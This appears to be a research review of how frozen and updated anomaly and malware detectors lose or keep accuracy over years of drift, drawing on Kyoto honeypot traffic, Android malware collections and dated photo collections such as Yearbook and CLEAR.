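The attacks come from 348 honeypots, machines that pose as ordinary computers to attract intruders. A honeypot never starts a connection itself, so almost everything that reaches it is unsolicited, and all of it was labelled as an attack. The normal traffic comes from another machine set up on the network, which ran a mail server and a DNS service (which translates domain names into numerical addresses) for a single domain. All of that machine's traffic was labelled as normal.

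Each record describes one connection by 14 features, such as the type of service, the duration, the number of bytes sent each way and how many recent connections went to the same address. Dragoi and colleagues drew about 25,000 normal connections from each month and trained the detectors on normal traffic only. They tested the detectors on held-out traffic from 2006 to 2010 and on traffic from two later periods, 2011 to 2013 and 2014 to 2015. The test data also contain attacks, in the proportion found in each year's recording.

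| Detector | AUROC, 2006–2010 | AUROC, 2011–2013 | AUROC, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| BERT | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| One-class SVM | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.496 |
| COPOD | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| ECOD | 0.848 | 0.449 | 0.492 |

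The first two are distance methods. Local outlier factor checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal inputs close to one point, then measures how far from that point a new input lands. An isolation forest splits the data at random and rates an input as more anomalous the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. An autoencoder scores each input by its reconstruction error. BERT is a small language model that hides some of the features and predicts them from the others, so its score is related to perplexity.

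The first five detectors in the table ended up with the ranking reversed, as did two others that Dragoi and colleagues tested. The last three in the table, one-class SVM, COPOD and ECOD, fell only to chance. One-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal data, while COPOD and ECOD measure how extreme each feature's value is. The remaining one of the eleven detectors was at chance from the start.

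The autoencoder's score was still informative in the last two years, because reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.80, about as good as the original score's at the beginning. But the operators would need labelled traffic to learn that the ranking had reversed, and making the same correction a few years earlier would have ruined a working detector.

Training on labelled attacks did not prevent the reversal. XGBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.998 in the first period, 0.986 in the second and 0.387 in the third. Of the six supervised models, the three that did best in the first two periods did worst in the last.

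### Why the ranking reversed

The ranking can reverse only if recent normal traffic differs more from the 2006 to 2010 training data than recent attacks do. Dragoi and colleagues checked this using a measure based on optimal transport, which estimates how much work it would take to rearrange one dataset into another. Normal traffic moved further from the training data over the years. By 2014 and 2015 it was very far away, while the attacks of those years had come close to the old normal traffic.

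They trace part of the change to DNS, which rose from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) found an even larger jump in UDP, the protocol that DNS usually runs on. UDP made up about 1% of connections from 2006 to 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. The figures may differ because Han and colleagues specifically studied changes in normal traffic.

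A jump like this could reverse a ranking even if no kind of traffic changed. AUROC is an average over the normal inputs, so it depends on which kinds of normal input are common. Suppose that attacks outscore normal mail connections 90% of the time but outscore normal DNS connections only 10% of the time. If a share q of normal connections is DNS, then

AUROC = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q

The AUROC falls from 0.89 when q is 1% to 0.22 when q is 85%. The detector in this example always rated DNS connections as strange, but at first there were too few of them to affect the AUROC much. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and the real attacks also changed, so this can be only part of the explanation.

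Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, attribute this to attackers updating their methods to look like normal traffic and slip past firewalls. That surely happens, but it fits this case poorly, because an attacker has reason to imitate current normal traffic, whereas these attacks resembled normal traffic from years earlier. Much honeypot traffic is also crude. Tada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017), in *Generating Kyoto 2016 Dataset for NIDS evaluation*, describe one address that opened 17.6 million connections in about three hours on 27 March 2015, spread evenly over 271 machines and nearly every possible port.

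Some detectors could tell the new normal traffic from attacks when they were trained on all ten years. Dragoi and colleagues report these results in the benchmark's code repository. Averaged over the whole period, deep SVDD and local outlier factor each have an AUROC of 0.88, and the isolation forest has 0.81. The autoencoder reaches only 0.64, so for some detectors the later mixture of traffic was probably harder to learn as well as unfamiliar.

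### Slow drift and one sudden change

The three-period table gives an impression of steady decline, but the yearly results do not. These are BERT's, on the full data:

| 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The ranking changes little for eight years, then reverses, and partly recovers in 2015. Dragoi and colleagues also scored BERT month by month. Its precision at picking out normal connections declined slowly through 2013 and dropped suddenly just before 2014. This precision depends on the share of normal traffic. Tada and colleagues count 1.7 million attacks in September 2012 but around ten million a month from June 2013, so a change in the mix of normal and attack traffic may explain some of the decline. It can't explain the collapse in AUROC,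 which does not depend on how common attacks are.

Han and colleagues find that normal traffic changed sharply in 2011 and 2014, and relatively slowly between other years. BERT's AUROC rose in 2011, so a sharp change doesn't necessarily make a detector worse.

Some of the apparent slow decline also comes from how Dragoi and colleagues prepared the data. They sorted durations and byte counts into 233 bins and treated the bins as categories, because BERT needs a fixed vocabulary. Without binning, the autoencoder's AUROC for the three periods was 0.90, 0.87 and 0.31, and the isolation forest's was 0.94, 0.95 and 0.33. The gradual loss almost vanished for these two, but the reversal in the last period remained. One-class SVM, COPOD and ECOD still lost between 0.10 and 0.13 by the middle period, which is perhaps a fair estimate of the effect of slow drift alone on them. COPOD and ECOD were still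 slightly above chance in the last period, at 0.60 and 0.61.

The toy calculation therefore predicts the right outcome but not how it came about, because it has normal scores gradually overtaking those of a fixed novelty. A team that tested XGBoost every year would have seen almost perfect scores until 2013, with no earlier decline from which to predict the collapse.

A single reversal in nine years is very weak evidence for projecting one per decade, or three in thirty years. If reversals occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every twenty months to one in more than three centuries. These frozen detectors also show no sign of compounding failures.

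### One network and its labels

All the normal traffic comes from one server that did two main jobs. If its owners changed how they used it around the end of 2013, that alone could have produced much of the shift. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) points out that the creators of the data never explained the shifts, and for that reason also tests on two other datasets. The normal traffic of a whole university, with thousands of users, might change more smoothly.

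The attack labels are doubtful too. Tada and colleagues found that about 70 million connections labelled as attacks came from the university's own addresses and were caused by badly configured equipment. That is around 11% of all connections labelled as attacks. If many of them fell in 2014 and 2015, mislabelling could explain some of the resemblance between late attacks and old normal traffic. Mislabelled training data seem a less likely cause, because BERT's performance also declined over time when Dragoi and colleagues mixed attacks into its training set.

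Attacks also outnumber normal connections, the opposite of what most detectors encounter. Dragoi and colleagues put the share of attacks at 89.5%, while it is 80% when calculated from Tada and colleagues' counts for the same ten years. The imbalance did not cause the reversal. Li and colleagues repeated the test with attacks cut to between 1% and 20% of the traffic and got much the same result for 2014 and 2015, with AUROCs of 0.37 for local outlier factor, 0.35 for deep SVDD and 0.19 for the autoencoder.

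The choice of dataset is a bigger obstacle to generalizing. Dragoi and colleagues searched many collections of network traffic, system logs and other measurements for one that covered a long time, changed naturally and was still difficult, and only Kyoto qualified. Most of the others were too short, too easy or artificial, but some of the logs showed no clear drift. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, which cover 244 days, a detector's AUROC was 0.72 at the start and about 0.75 at the end. Because Kyoto was chosen partly for its drift, its results show that a detector's ranking can reverse within a few years in real data, but not how common this is.

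### Learning from one year to the next

Dragoi and colleagues tried to make BERT more durable with distillation, in which a new model learns partly from an old one. They trained the first model on traffic from 2006. For each following year, they started a new model of the same size and trained it both to predict that year's traffic and to match the previous model's predictions. The final model, trained on 2010 traffic, had an average AUROC over 2011 to 2015 about 3 points higher than that of a model trained on all the training years at once.

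The gain is small compared with another effect in the same results. The table compares models whose training stopped after 2007 with models whose training continued to 2010.

| Training method | Average AUROC 2011–2015, trained to 2007 | Average AUROC 2011–2015, trained to 2010 | AUROC in 2014, trained to 2007 | AUROC in 2014, trained to 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years together | 0.713 | 0.627 | 0.286 | 0.212 |
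| One model, updated yearly | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.330 | 0.206 |
| Distillation | 0.754 | 0.661 | 0.437 | 0.231 |

With every method, adding three more years of training data, from 2008 to 2010, made the detector worse on future traffic. The extra data helped only with 2011, the following year. A more recently trained detector is therefore not always safer. The models may have learned the traffic patterns of those years in more detail, and those patterns did not last.

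Distillation requires traffic that someone has confirmed to be normal, and it assumes that what the old model learned still applies. The updates stopped in 2010, so this experiment does not show whether a detector updated every year would have recovered after 2014.

### Judging each input against its batch

Li and colleagues compare each input with the others that arrive at about the same time, instead of with the training data. Their starting point is batch normalization, a standard component of neural networks. For a batch with mean m and standard deviation d in each feature, the simplest version of the score is

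s(x) = ‖(x − m)/d‖²

If drift adds the same amount to every input, it adds that amount to m as well, so the score does not change. Rescaling every input by the same factor also cancels out. The full method puts this step between the layers of a neural network. The network trains on many related datasets, one for each year plus copies with the features in a different order. Each dataset also includes some inputs from the others, which serve as known anomalies.

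On data from 2014 and 2015 with 1% attacks, this raised the AUROC of deep SVDD from 0.35 to 0.62. With 20% attacks, the AUROC was 0.59. A second version, built on a different detector, stayed at 0.62 throughout. None of the ten other detectors in the comparison scored above chance on those years. An AUROC of 0.62 is still weak, but it means the detector ranks attacks as more anomalous than normal traffic more often than not.

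Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the new data are related to the training sets, inputs arrive in batches, and most inputs in each batch are normal. The last assumption is the most fragile. Suppose that attacks differ from normal inputs by a distance D in one feature and make up a share a of the batch. The batch mean then lies aD from the normal inputs and (1 − a)D from the attacks. With 20% attacks, the attacks are four times as far from the mean as the normal inputs. With 50%, the two are equally far, and with 80%, the normal inputs are four times as far as the attacks, which reverses the ranking.

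At least 80% of the connections in the real Kyoto recording are attacks, which breaks this assumption, so the result depends heavily on the reduced share of attacks. Most organizations see far fewer attacks, but an attacker can flood a network with them. At the average rate, about 6,000 normal connections would have arrived during the three-hour flood of March 2015, so attacks outnumbered them by nearly 3,000 to one.

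Batch normalization also prevents the detector from detecting changes that affect the whole stream equally. Over several decades, most of the stream could drift into a state that the system handles badly, and each batch would still look normal relative to its own statistics. The errors would not compound inside the detector, however, because the network's weights stay fixed and it scores each batch separately.

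### Updating with labels, real or guessed

Han and colleagues update the detector itself. Their system, OWAD, tests whether normal traffic has changed, picks out the connections that best represent the change and asks an analyst to label them. It then retrains the detector on the new normal examples while protecting the parts of the network that matter most for old ones. For a detector trained on Kyoto traffic from 2007, OWAD raised the AUROC by 0.09 in 2011 and by 0.22 in 2013, compared with no update. They estimate that 5,000 labelled connections a year would be enough. The method relies on the analyst still being able to recognize normal traffic after it has changed.

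Mousavipour and colleagues update the model with its own labels instead of an analyst's. They train it on labelled traffic from 2007, use it to label traffic from 2011, and then update it with those labels. Across their three datasets, they report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) up to 11.7% better than OWAD's. But the method works only if the old model labels most of the new traffic correctly. That was plausible in 2011, when detectors like BERT still ranked attacks well above normal connections. In 2014, a model with a reversed ranking would have labelled much of the normal traffic as attacks and then learned from those labels.

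Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) propose a more cautious design in *When Normality Shifts*. Their detector updates mainly on the inputs it classifies as normal with the most confidence, and limits what it learns from suspicious ones. They report the best overall results on 15 datasets, but the shifts were artificial. After a reversal like Kyoto's, many of the inputs that looked most normal would be attacks.

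## Twelve years of Android apps

The Kyoto data cover one network for nine years and contain one collapse. The Android data cover a longer period and far more sources. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) includes just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes about 860,000 from the same years. Both leave out 2015 because AndroZoo, the archive they used, has too few valid entries for that year.

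Few fields have a record like AndroZoo, which stores apps with their submission dates and their results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Both teams count an app as malware if at least four programs flag it and as benign if none does, and they discard the rest. They can therefore train a classifier on old apps and test it on any later year without paying experts to label the apps.

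The record is also unusual because some of the drift is deliberate. Malware authors make money by evading detection, as Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transcending Transcend*, so they keep changing their code. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, cite research showing that malware authors often submit drafts to services like VirusTotal and revise them until no antivirus program flags them. Ordinary drift can move scores towards a threshold or away from it, but deliberate drift moves malware towards whatever the detectors accept. It also affects the labels, because malware that no antivirus program detects enters both collections as a benign app. The true share of missed malware is therefore probably higher than the measured share.

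### Fewer alarms and more missed malware

Haque and colleagues began with ordinary malware classifiers, which are not novelty detectors. They described each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code. They trained the classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and then tested them on two later periods, following the design of the Kyoto benchmark. These are the results for LightGBM, a common classifier built from decision trees:

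| Test period | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

These figures measure malware detection, whether the kind of malware is new or old, so they are not miss rates and false-alarm rates for detecting novelty. The AUROC likewise measures how well a classifier separates malicious apps from benign ones. The other three classifiers missed between 64% and 70% of malware in the last period.

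An operator would have had trouble noticing this failure. If one app in ten is malicious, LightGBM flags about 122 of every thousand apps at the first period's error rates, and 80% of those are malware. At the last period's error rates, it flags 48, and 75% are malware. The operator would see fewer alarms, almost as reliable as before, which looks like a fall in malware. Checking 50 randomly chosen apps that LightGBM had cleared would reveal the problem with little work. An expert would find 0.1 malicious apps on average in the first period and about three in the last.

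Haque and colleagues suggest that fewer benign apps were wrongly flagged because benign apps behave more consistently over time. Kamol and colleagues found the opposite in their own collection, where benign apps drifted further from their 2013 features than malware did. A likelier explanation is that LightGBM learned the marks of malware from 2013 and 2014, and newer apps, both benign and malicious, have fewer of them.

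The share of malware that LightGBM missed jumped between 2016 and 2017, which the average for the two years doesn't show. Because the period has only two years, its standard deviation of 31 points implies that LightGBM missed roughly a quarter of malware in 2016 and three quarters in 2017, when its AUROC was probably not far above 0.5. A change in the most common malware families (groups of related malicious apps) may explain the jump. In McNdroid, the kuguo family fell from 4,025 apps in 2016 to 3 in 2017 and dowgin fell from 2,259 to 32, while dnotua, which had only two apps in 2013, rose from 35 to 3,547.

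Haque and colleagues report that the classifiers did better from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. The classifiers were frozen, so the apps must have become easier for them to classify. Several old families returned in 2019, including smsreg, which went from 142 apps to 5,069. The errors seem to depend more on which families are active than on how many years have passed.

On API Graph, an older collection covering 2012 to 2018, the share of malware missed levelled off. LightGBM, trained on 2012 data, missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and an average of 45% over the next four years. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.96, so much of the loss came from a misplaced threshold, which a few fresh labels could have corrected. In LAMDA, the ranking itself got worse. The errors did not compound in either collection.

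### Choosing what experts label

Security companies update their classifiers, but they can label only a small share of new apps. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store and that an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. A novelty detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would raise up to 500 false alarms a day.

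Researchers therefore often use novelty detectors to rank apps. In this form of active learning, experts label a fixed number of the highest-ranked apps each month, and the developers retrain the malware classifier with the new labels. Because the number is fixed, drift can't change how many apps the experts receive. This removes one of the two ways a detector can lose calibration, but the detector still has to rank the apps correctly.

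CADE (contrastive autoencoder for drifting detection and explanation) is a distance detector built to find such apps. Yang, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *CADE* (2021); this is a third Yang. Its first part is an autoencoder, which compresses each app's features x into a short list of numbers and rebuilds them as x̂. For pairs of training apps, the training objective is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ [(1 − y) d² + y max(0, m − d)²]

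where d is the distance between the two compressed apps, λ sets the weight of the second part, and y is 0 if the apps belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. A class here is a malware family or the benign apps as a whole. The objective pulls apps of the same class together and pushes apps of different classes apart until they are m units from each other.

CADE then averages the compressed apps of each class to get the class's centroid. For class i, it records the median distance of the training apps from the centroid, med_i, and how much the distances typically deviate from that median, MAD_i. If a new app lies at distance d_i from the centroid of class i, its score is

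s(x) = min_i |d_i − med_i| / MAD_i

and CADE flags it if the score exceeds 3.5. Suppose a family has a median distance of 2 and a typical deviation of 0.5. An app 3 units from the centroid scores 2 and passes, while one 4 units away scores 4 and raises an alarm, unless it fits another class. In a looser family with a deviation of 1, the second app would also pass. The absolute value has an odd effect. An app exactly on the centroid of the first family scores 4 as well, so CADE may flag it for being too close, much as the typicality test rejects an image whose density is too high.

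Transcendent, the system that Barbero and colleagues describe, starts from the classifier's own decision and asks whether earlier apps support it. It needs a nonconformity measure, a number that grows as an app becomes less like a given set of examples. The distance from a class centroid would do, and so would the classifier's probability for the class with its sign reversed. When the classifier assigns a label to a new app, Transcendent proceeds as follows:

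1. It calculates the app's nonconformity with the training apps that have that label.
2. It calculates the same number for each of those training apps, compared with the others.
3. It takes the share of training apps that are at least as nonconforming as the new one. This share is the p-value, or credibility.
4. If the credibility is below a threshold chosen for that label, it rejects the classifier's decision and quarantines the app for an expert.

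If the classifier calls an app benign and only 50 of 10,000 benign training apps are at least as strange, the credibility is 0.005. As a novelty score, it would be 1 minus the credibility. (P-values of this kind can also help to set alarm thresholds in general.)

The p-value depends only on the order of the nonconformity scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it, but a poor nonconformity measure still gives poor p-values. If the measure is the classifier's probability, a new family that the classifier confidently labels benign gets high credibility and is accepted. Yang and colleagues object that ordinary distances work badly when apps have thousands of features that are mostly zero, which is why CADE learns its own distance. Barbero and colleagues mention that neither system could detect a new family whose recorded features are indistinguishable from those of benign apps. This resembles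 feature collapse, except that the information is already missing from the network's input.

### Labels that reach the new malware

Yang and colleagues reported an average F1 of at least 0.96 for CADE. Using a security company's collection of Windows malware, they trained it on 10 families and tested it on 160 new ones, and it scored an F1 of 0.95. These scores measure how well CADE detects novelty, whereas Kamol and colleagues tested how well a malware classifier performs when CADE helps keep it up to date.

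They compared CADE with a method from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023). The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for detecting malware using features from each app's code and list of permissions. The first row is for a classifier trained on data from 2013 and not updated since.

| Method | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, no new labels | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
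| CADE, 50 labels a month | 87.1 | 47.2 | 18.6 |
| CADE, 200 labels a month | 90.1 | 52.2 | 21.1 |
| CADE, 400 labels a month | 92.4 | 52.2 | 20.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 labels a month | 89.4 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, 200 labels a month | 93.7 | 86.2 | 70.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, 400 labels a month | 95.9 | 87.0 | 70.5 |

After 2014, Chen and colleagues' method does better with 50 labels a month than CADE does with 400. In the last period, CADE hardly benefits from eight times as many labels. The number of labels therefore doesn't explain the gap between the methods. The choice of which apps to label may not explain all of it either, because the two methods also update different classifiers.

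Chen and colleagues had already found a weakness in CADE when most apps are benign, as they are in practice. CADE's training objective treats two apps from different malware families as just as different as a malicious and a benign app, so it does not specifically encourage a new family to land near other malware. The researchers trained a network of CADE's type on benign apps and two malware families, then showed it a third family, admogo. About half of the admogo apps landed in or near the benign region, where a distance detector does not flag them as unusual.

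Their own training objective sets three rules for the distance between apps. Two apps from the same malware family should be as close as possible, two malicious apps from different families should lie within a distance m, and a malicious and a benign app should be at least 2m apart. After this training, the admogo apps landed among the malware, although the training data contained no apps from that family. To choose apps for labelling, the method pairs each new app with training apps, assumes the classifier's label for it is correct, and scores how badly the pairs violate the three rules. An app that the classifier labels benign but lies close to known malware gets a high score.

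On API Graph, with 200 labels a month, this method missed 9% of malware on average, compared with 14% for the best earlier method and 38% for a frozen classifier. It assumes that new malware will resemble old malware more than it resembles benign apps. The results suggest that this assumption held reasonably well for several years, but malware authors have a strong incentive to make it false.

CADE's weakness can also perpetuate itself. If a new family lands among the benign apps, CADE doesn't send it to the experts, so the retrained classifier learns nothing about it and misses it again the next month. In a case study, Chen and colleagues found that their method selected apps from the family that caused the most misses and recovered quickly, while the comparison method never selected that family. In the toy equation for the displaced threshold, k moves from a negative value back to zero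 for families that the selection misses. The error then persists, which is less serious than if it compounded.

### Why the late scores are so low

The F1 scores for 2018 to 2025 make both methods look worse than they were, because malware nearly disappears from the data at the end. McNdroid has 37,061 malicious apps from 2014 but only 760 from 2024 and 612 from 2025, against about 50,000 benign apps in each of those two years. F1 depends on this mix:

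F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

Applying two fixed pairs of error rates to the apps of 2014 and 2024 shows how much this matters. The first pair comes from Haque and colleagues, who found that CADE missed 47% of malware and wrongly flagged 17% of benign apps on LAMDA. The second comes from Chen and colleagues, who report it for their own method on API Graph.

| Error rates | F1 with the apps of 2014 | F1 with the apps of 2024 |
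|---|---|---|
| 47% missed, 17% wrongly flagged | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 9% missed, 0.5% wrongly flagged | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Both scores fall between the columns and the gap between them nearly doubles, although neither detector changes. The 34-point gap in 2016 and 2017, when malware was plentiful, is therefore more reliable evidence than the later 49-point gap. The mix of malware and benign apps may also explain how CADE could score below a frozen classifier that received no labels, if CADE wrongly flagged many more benign apps. Both of CADE's error rates were much higher on LAMDA than on API Graph, where it missed only 12% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps.

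Recent malware is scarce in the datasets partly because AndroZoo has few recent samples and antivirus verdicts take time to settle. When Haque and colleagues rechecked the malware from 2013, more antivirus programs flagged it than before in 91% of cases. Some malware from 2024 may still be among the apps that both teams discarded or counted as benign.

How developers use the labels also matters. Kamol and colleagues retrained a neural network once a year with every label available. When they used only the newest year's apps, its average F1 over all years fell from 72.7 after the 2023 update to 31.8 after the 2025 update, because the last two years contained so little malware to learn from. When they trained on everything collected so far, the average reached 91.4. That figure doesn't show how well the network would do on future apps, since by then it had trained on apps from every year in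 the test.

Developers can also save effort by retraining only when the incoming apps have changed. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) look for changes in whole batches of malware, for example in the ratio of outliers to ordinary samples. Their classifiers were almost as accurate as ones retrained at every interval, with far fewer retrainings. The method needs labels only for retraining, not for detecting changes.

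### Doubt and disagreement as warnings

Kamol and colleagues used the entropy of a classifier's predictions to test whether it is less certain about "drifted" apps. With the same features as in the CADE comparison, the average entropy in 2016 was 0.479 for drifted apps and 0.340 for the others. The gap had almost vanished by 2023 to 2025.

The experiment can't show that confidence gradually stops working as a novelty score. An app counts as "drifted" here if its label was later revised, which makes it a disputed case but not necessarily a new kind of app. Kamol and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each year, so none of the classifiers was out of date. And the late years have very few revised labels, as they warn. In LAMDA, which uses the same archive, VirusTotal had cleared 1,108 of the malicious apps from 2017 by the second check, but only 15 from 2023 and none from 2024 or 2025.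 The 2016 result does suggest classifiers are less certain about apps whose labels are disputed.

Another of their experiments does follow ageing classifiers. They trained three on the same 2013 apps. One used the code and permissions, one used the app's behaviour in a test environment, and one used the pattern of calls between functions. Agreement between the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. Kappa can be misleading when almost every app is benign, but the plain counts also changed. In 2024 and 2025, the behaviour classifier disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps.

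The image ensembles mostly failed to disagree under shift, probably because their members relied on the same features. Classifiers with different inputs have less in common, so their disagreement may be a better sign of drift. Here they disagree on 30% of apps, which at 10,000 apps a day would give experts 3,000 to label. That is too many for choosing which apps to label, but the owners could have used the disagreement to detect that something had changed.

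An app's behaviour should be harder to disguise than its code, because malware has to do something harmful to serve its purpose. Saul and colleagues applied this idea to Windows malware. They had Gemini 3, a large language model from Google, write detection rules from records of what malicious programs did, and kept only the rules that flagged no benign program in the first month. A system that combined these rules with the model's own judgement and an ordinary classifier had an F1 of 0.975 both at the start and a year later, without retraining. The classifier alone fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

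In McNdroid, by contrast, most classifiers did worse with behaviour than with code and permissions, perhaps because they received behaviour as counts and compressed encodings that lose much of its meaning. Saul and colleagues' test also lasted only a year, and its malware dates from 2019 and 2020. Gemini 3 is several years newer, so it may have learned about those malware families from its training data, an advantage it would not have against future malware.

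## Photographs across decades, and whether time itself does the damage

Attackers caused part of the drift in the Kyoto and Android records. People don't change their clothes or hairstyles to evade detectors, so collections of old photographs better show the effects of ordinary change. In these collections, the losses are mostly gradual, and some reverse without any repair.

### School portraits from 1930 to 2013

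The longest record is Yearbook, a collection of about 33,000 small greyscale portraits of American high-school students from 1930 to 2013. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier to predict gender from the portraits taken before 1970, then tested it on the later ones. Accuracy was 98% on held-out portraits from the training years and averaged 79.5% on the later ones. In the worst year it was 63%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

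Performance did not decline steadily over time. The classifier never changed after training, yet it did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Yao and colleagues attribute the drift to changing fashion and social norms. Perhaps the network relied on hairstyles, which may have differed less between boys and girls in some years than in others, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

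These results concern classification only. Every portrait belonged to one of the two known classes, so the drift was pure covariate shift, and the experiment doesn't show whether a novelty detector would have raised an alarm. It also can't show how common such losses are, because Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. Among those datasets, the size of the loss depended little on the length of time. A classifier that predicted hospital readmissions lost 12 percentage points within six years, while the Yearbook classifier lost 18 over more than four decades.

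### Ten years of Flickr

CLEAR covers a shorter period with more varied pictures. In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs by upload date, from 2004 to 2014, and divided them into eleven groups of equal size. In ten of the groups, they labelled pictures of ten subjects whose appearance changes quickly, including computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay. A larger version covers 100 subjects. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) treats the ten labelled groups as one per year, though equal-sized groups match calendar years only roughly.

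On the 100-class version, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell only from 96.6% in the first period to 96.1% in the last, according to the 2026 study of novelty detectors described below.

CLEAR is an easy test for CLIP, for two reasons. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to select the 0.1% of pictures in each period that best matched each subject, then had people remove the mistakes. A camera that had changed too much for CLIP to recognize would probably never have entered the dataset. CLIP also dates from 2021, so its training data may well include pictures from the whole decade. The test therefore shows that a model can handle change that its training data probably covered, but a detector meant to last until 2050 would also have to handle change that came after its training.

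### Detectors retrained in every period

*Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested novelty detection on both collections. It builds on SCONE, which trains a network to give normal images low energy scores and novel images high ones. Temp-SCONE adds a penalty for unstable confidence. The penalty grows if the network's confidence falls on normal images or rises on corrupted ones compared with the previous period.

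Both methods retrain the network in every period, so the results don't show how a frozen detector performs over time. The training data also include unlabelled images from the same collection as the novel test images. For CLEAR, the novel images were scenes or house numbers, which look quite unlike most of CLEAR's subjects. For Yearbook, they were faces from another collection, FairFace, so the detector had to recognize a change of source more than a new kind of object.

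The study presents its period-by-period results on these collections only as graphs. On Yearbook, all the methods got worse and then recovered, which fits the uneven decline in Wild-Time. On CLEAR, the penalty helped a vision transformer detect novelty in the later periods, but the results for a convolutional network were mixed.

The study does give figures for a test in which one dataset abruptly replaces another. The novel images were always LSUN scenes, and the miss rates are for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

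| Normal images | SCONE accuracy | SCONE miss rate | Temp-SCONE miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CIFAR-10 | 93% | 4% | 4% |
| 2. Imagenette | 5% | 45% | 49% |
| 3. CINIC-10 | 75% | 22% | 28% |
| 4. STL-10 | 48% | 17% | 21% |

Imagenette consists mostly of objects that CIFAR-10 lacks, such as parachutes and petrol pumps, while CINIC-10 and STL-10 largely return to CIFAR-10's classes. The miss rate jumped when the classes changed and fell when they returned, whereas a detector that decayed with every step would have had its highest miss rate at the end.

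### A fixed threshold and a moving picture of normal

Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, followed detectors through all ten periods of CLEAR. Their starting point is DPM (dual-pattern matching), which gets two signals from CLIP. One is how well a picture matches the closest known class name. The other is how much its pattern of similarities to all the class names resembles the average pattern for a known class. T-QPM computes the same two signals for the picture's caption. With the sign reversed so that higher means more novel, its score is

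s(x) = −M(picture) − β T(picture) + γ M(caption) + η T(caption)

where M is the match with a class name and T is how typical the pattern is. The caption terms have the opposite sign because a novel picture may have a caption that sounds familiar.

T-QPM is a maintained detector: in each period it recalculates the average patterns from labelled normal images and relearns the weights β and η, while CLIP stays fixed. It sets its threshold once, in the first period, so that about 1% of normal training images would raise an alarm. Later training penalizes changes in the share of normal images that fall beyond that threshold.

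In the table, the normal images come from the 100 classes of CLEAR and the novel ones from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The miss rates are for a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Period | DPM miss rate | T-QPM miss rate | DPM AUROC | T-QPM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 13.6% | 0.883 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 41.3% | 16.6% | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 41.5% | 17.4% | 0.881 | 0.966 |
| 4 | 41.6% | 16.3% | 0.878 | 0.967 |
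| 5 | 43.5% | 18.3% | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 43.9% | 16.8% | 0.869 | 0.963 |
| 7 | 43.3% | 19.4% | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| 8 | 45.5% | 19.7% | 0.857 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 46.7% | 20.5% | 0.855 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 47.7% | 20.5% | 0.848 | 0.956 |

T-QPM detects far more novel images than DPM throughout. Naiknaware and Sekeh also conclude that it degrades significantly more slowly, but the evidence is mixed. Its AUROC falls about half as much as DPM's, but its miss rate rises more, by 6.9 points against 6.2. Averaged over all five collections of novel images, the miss rate rises by 4.5 points for T-QPM and 5.0 for DPM. Fresh labels therefore produced a much better detector, but its misses grew only slightly more slowly.

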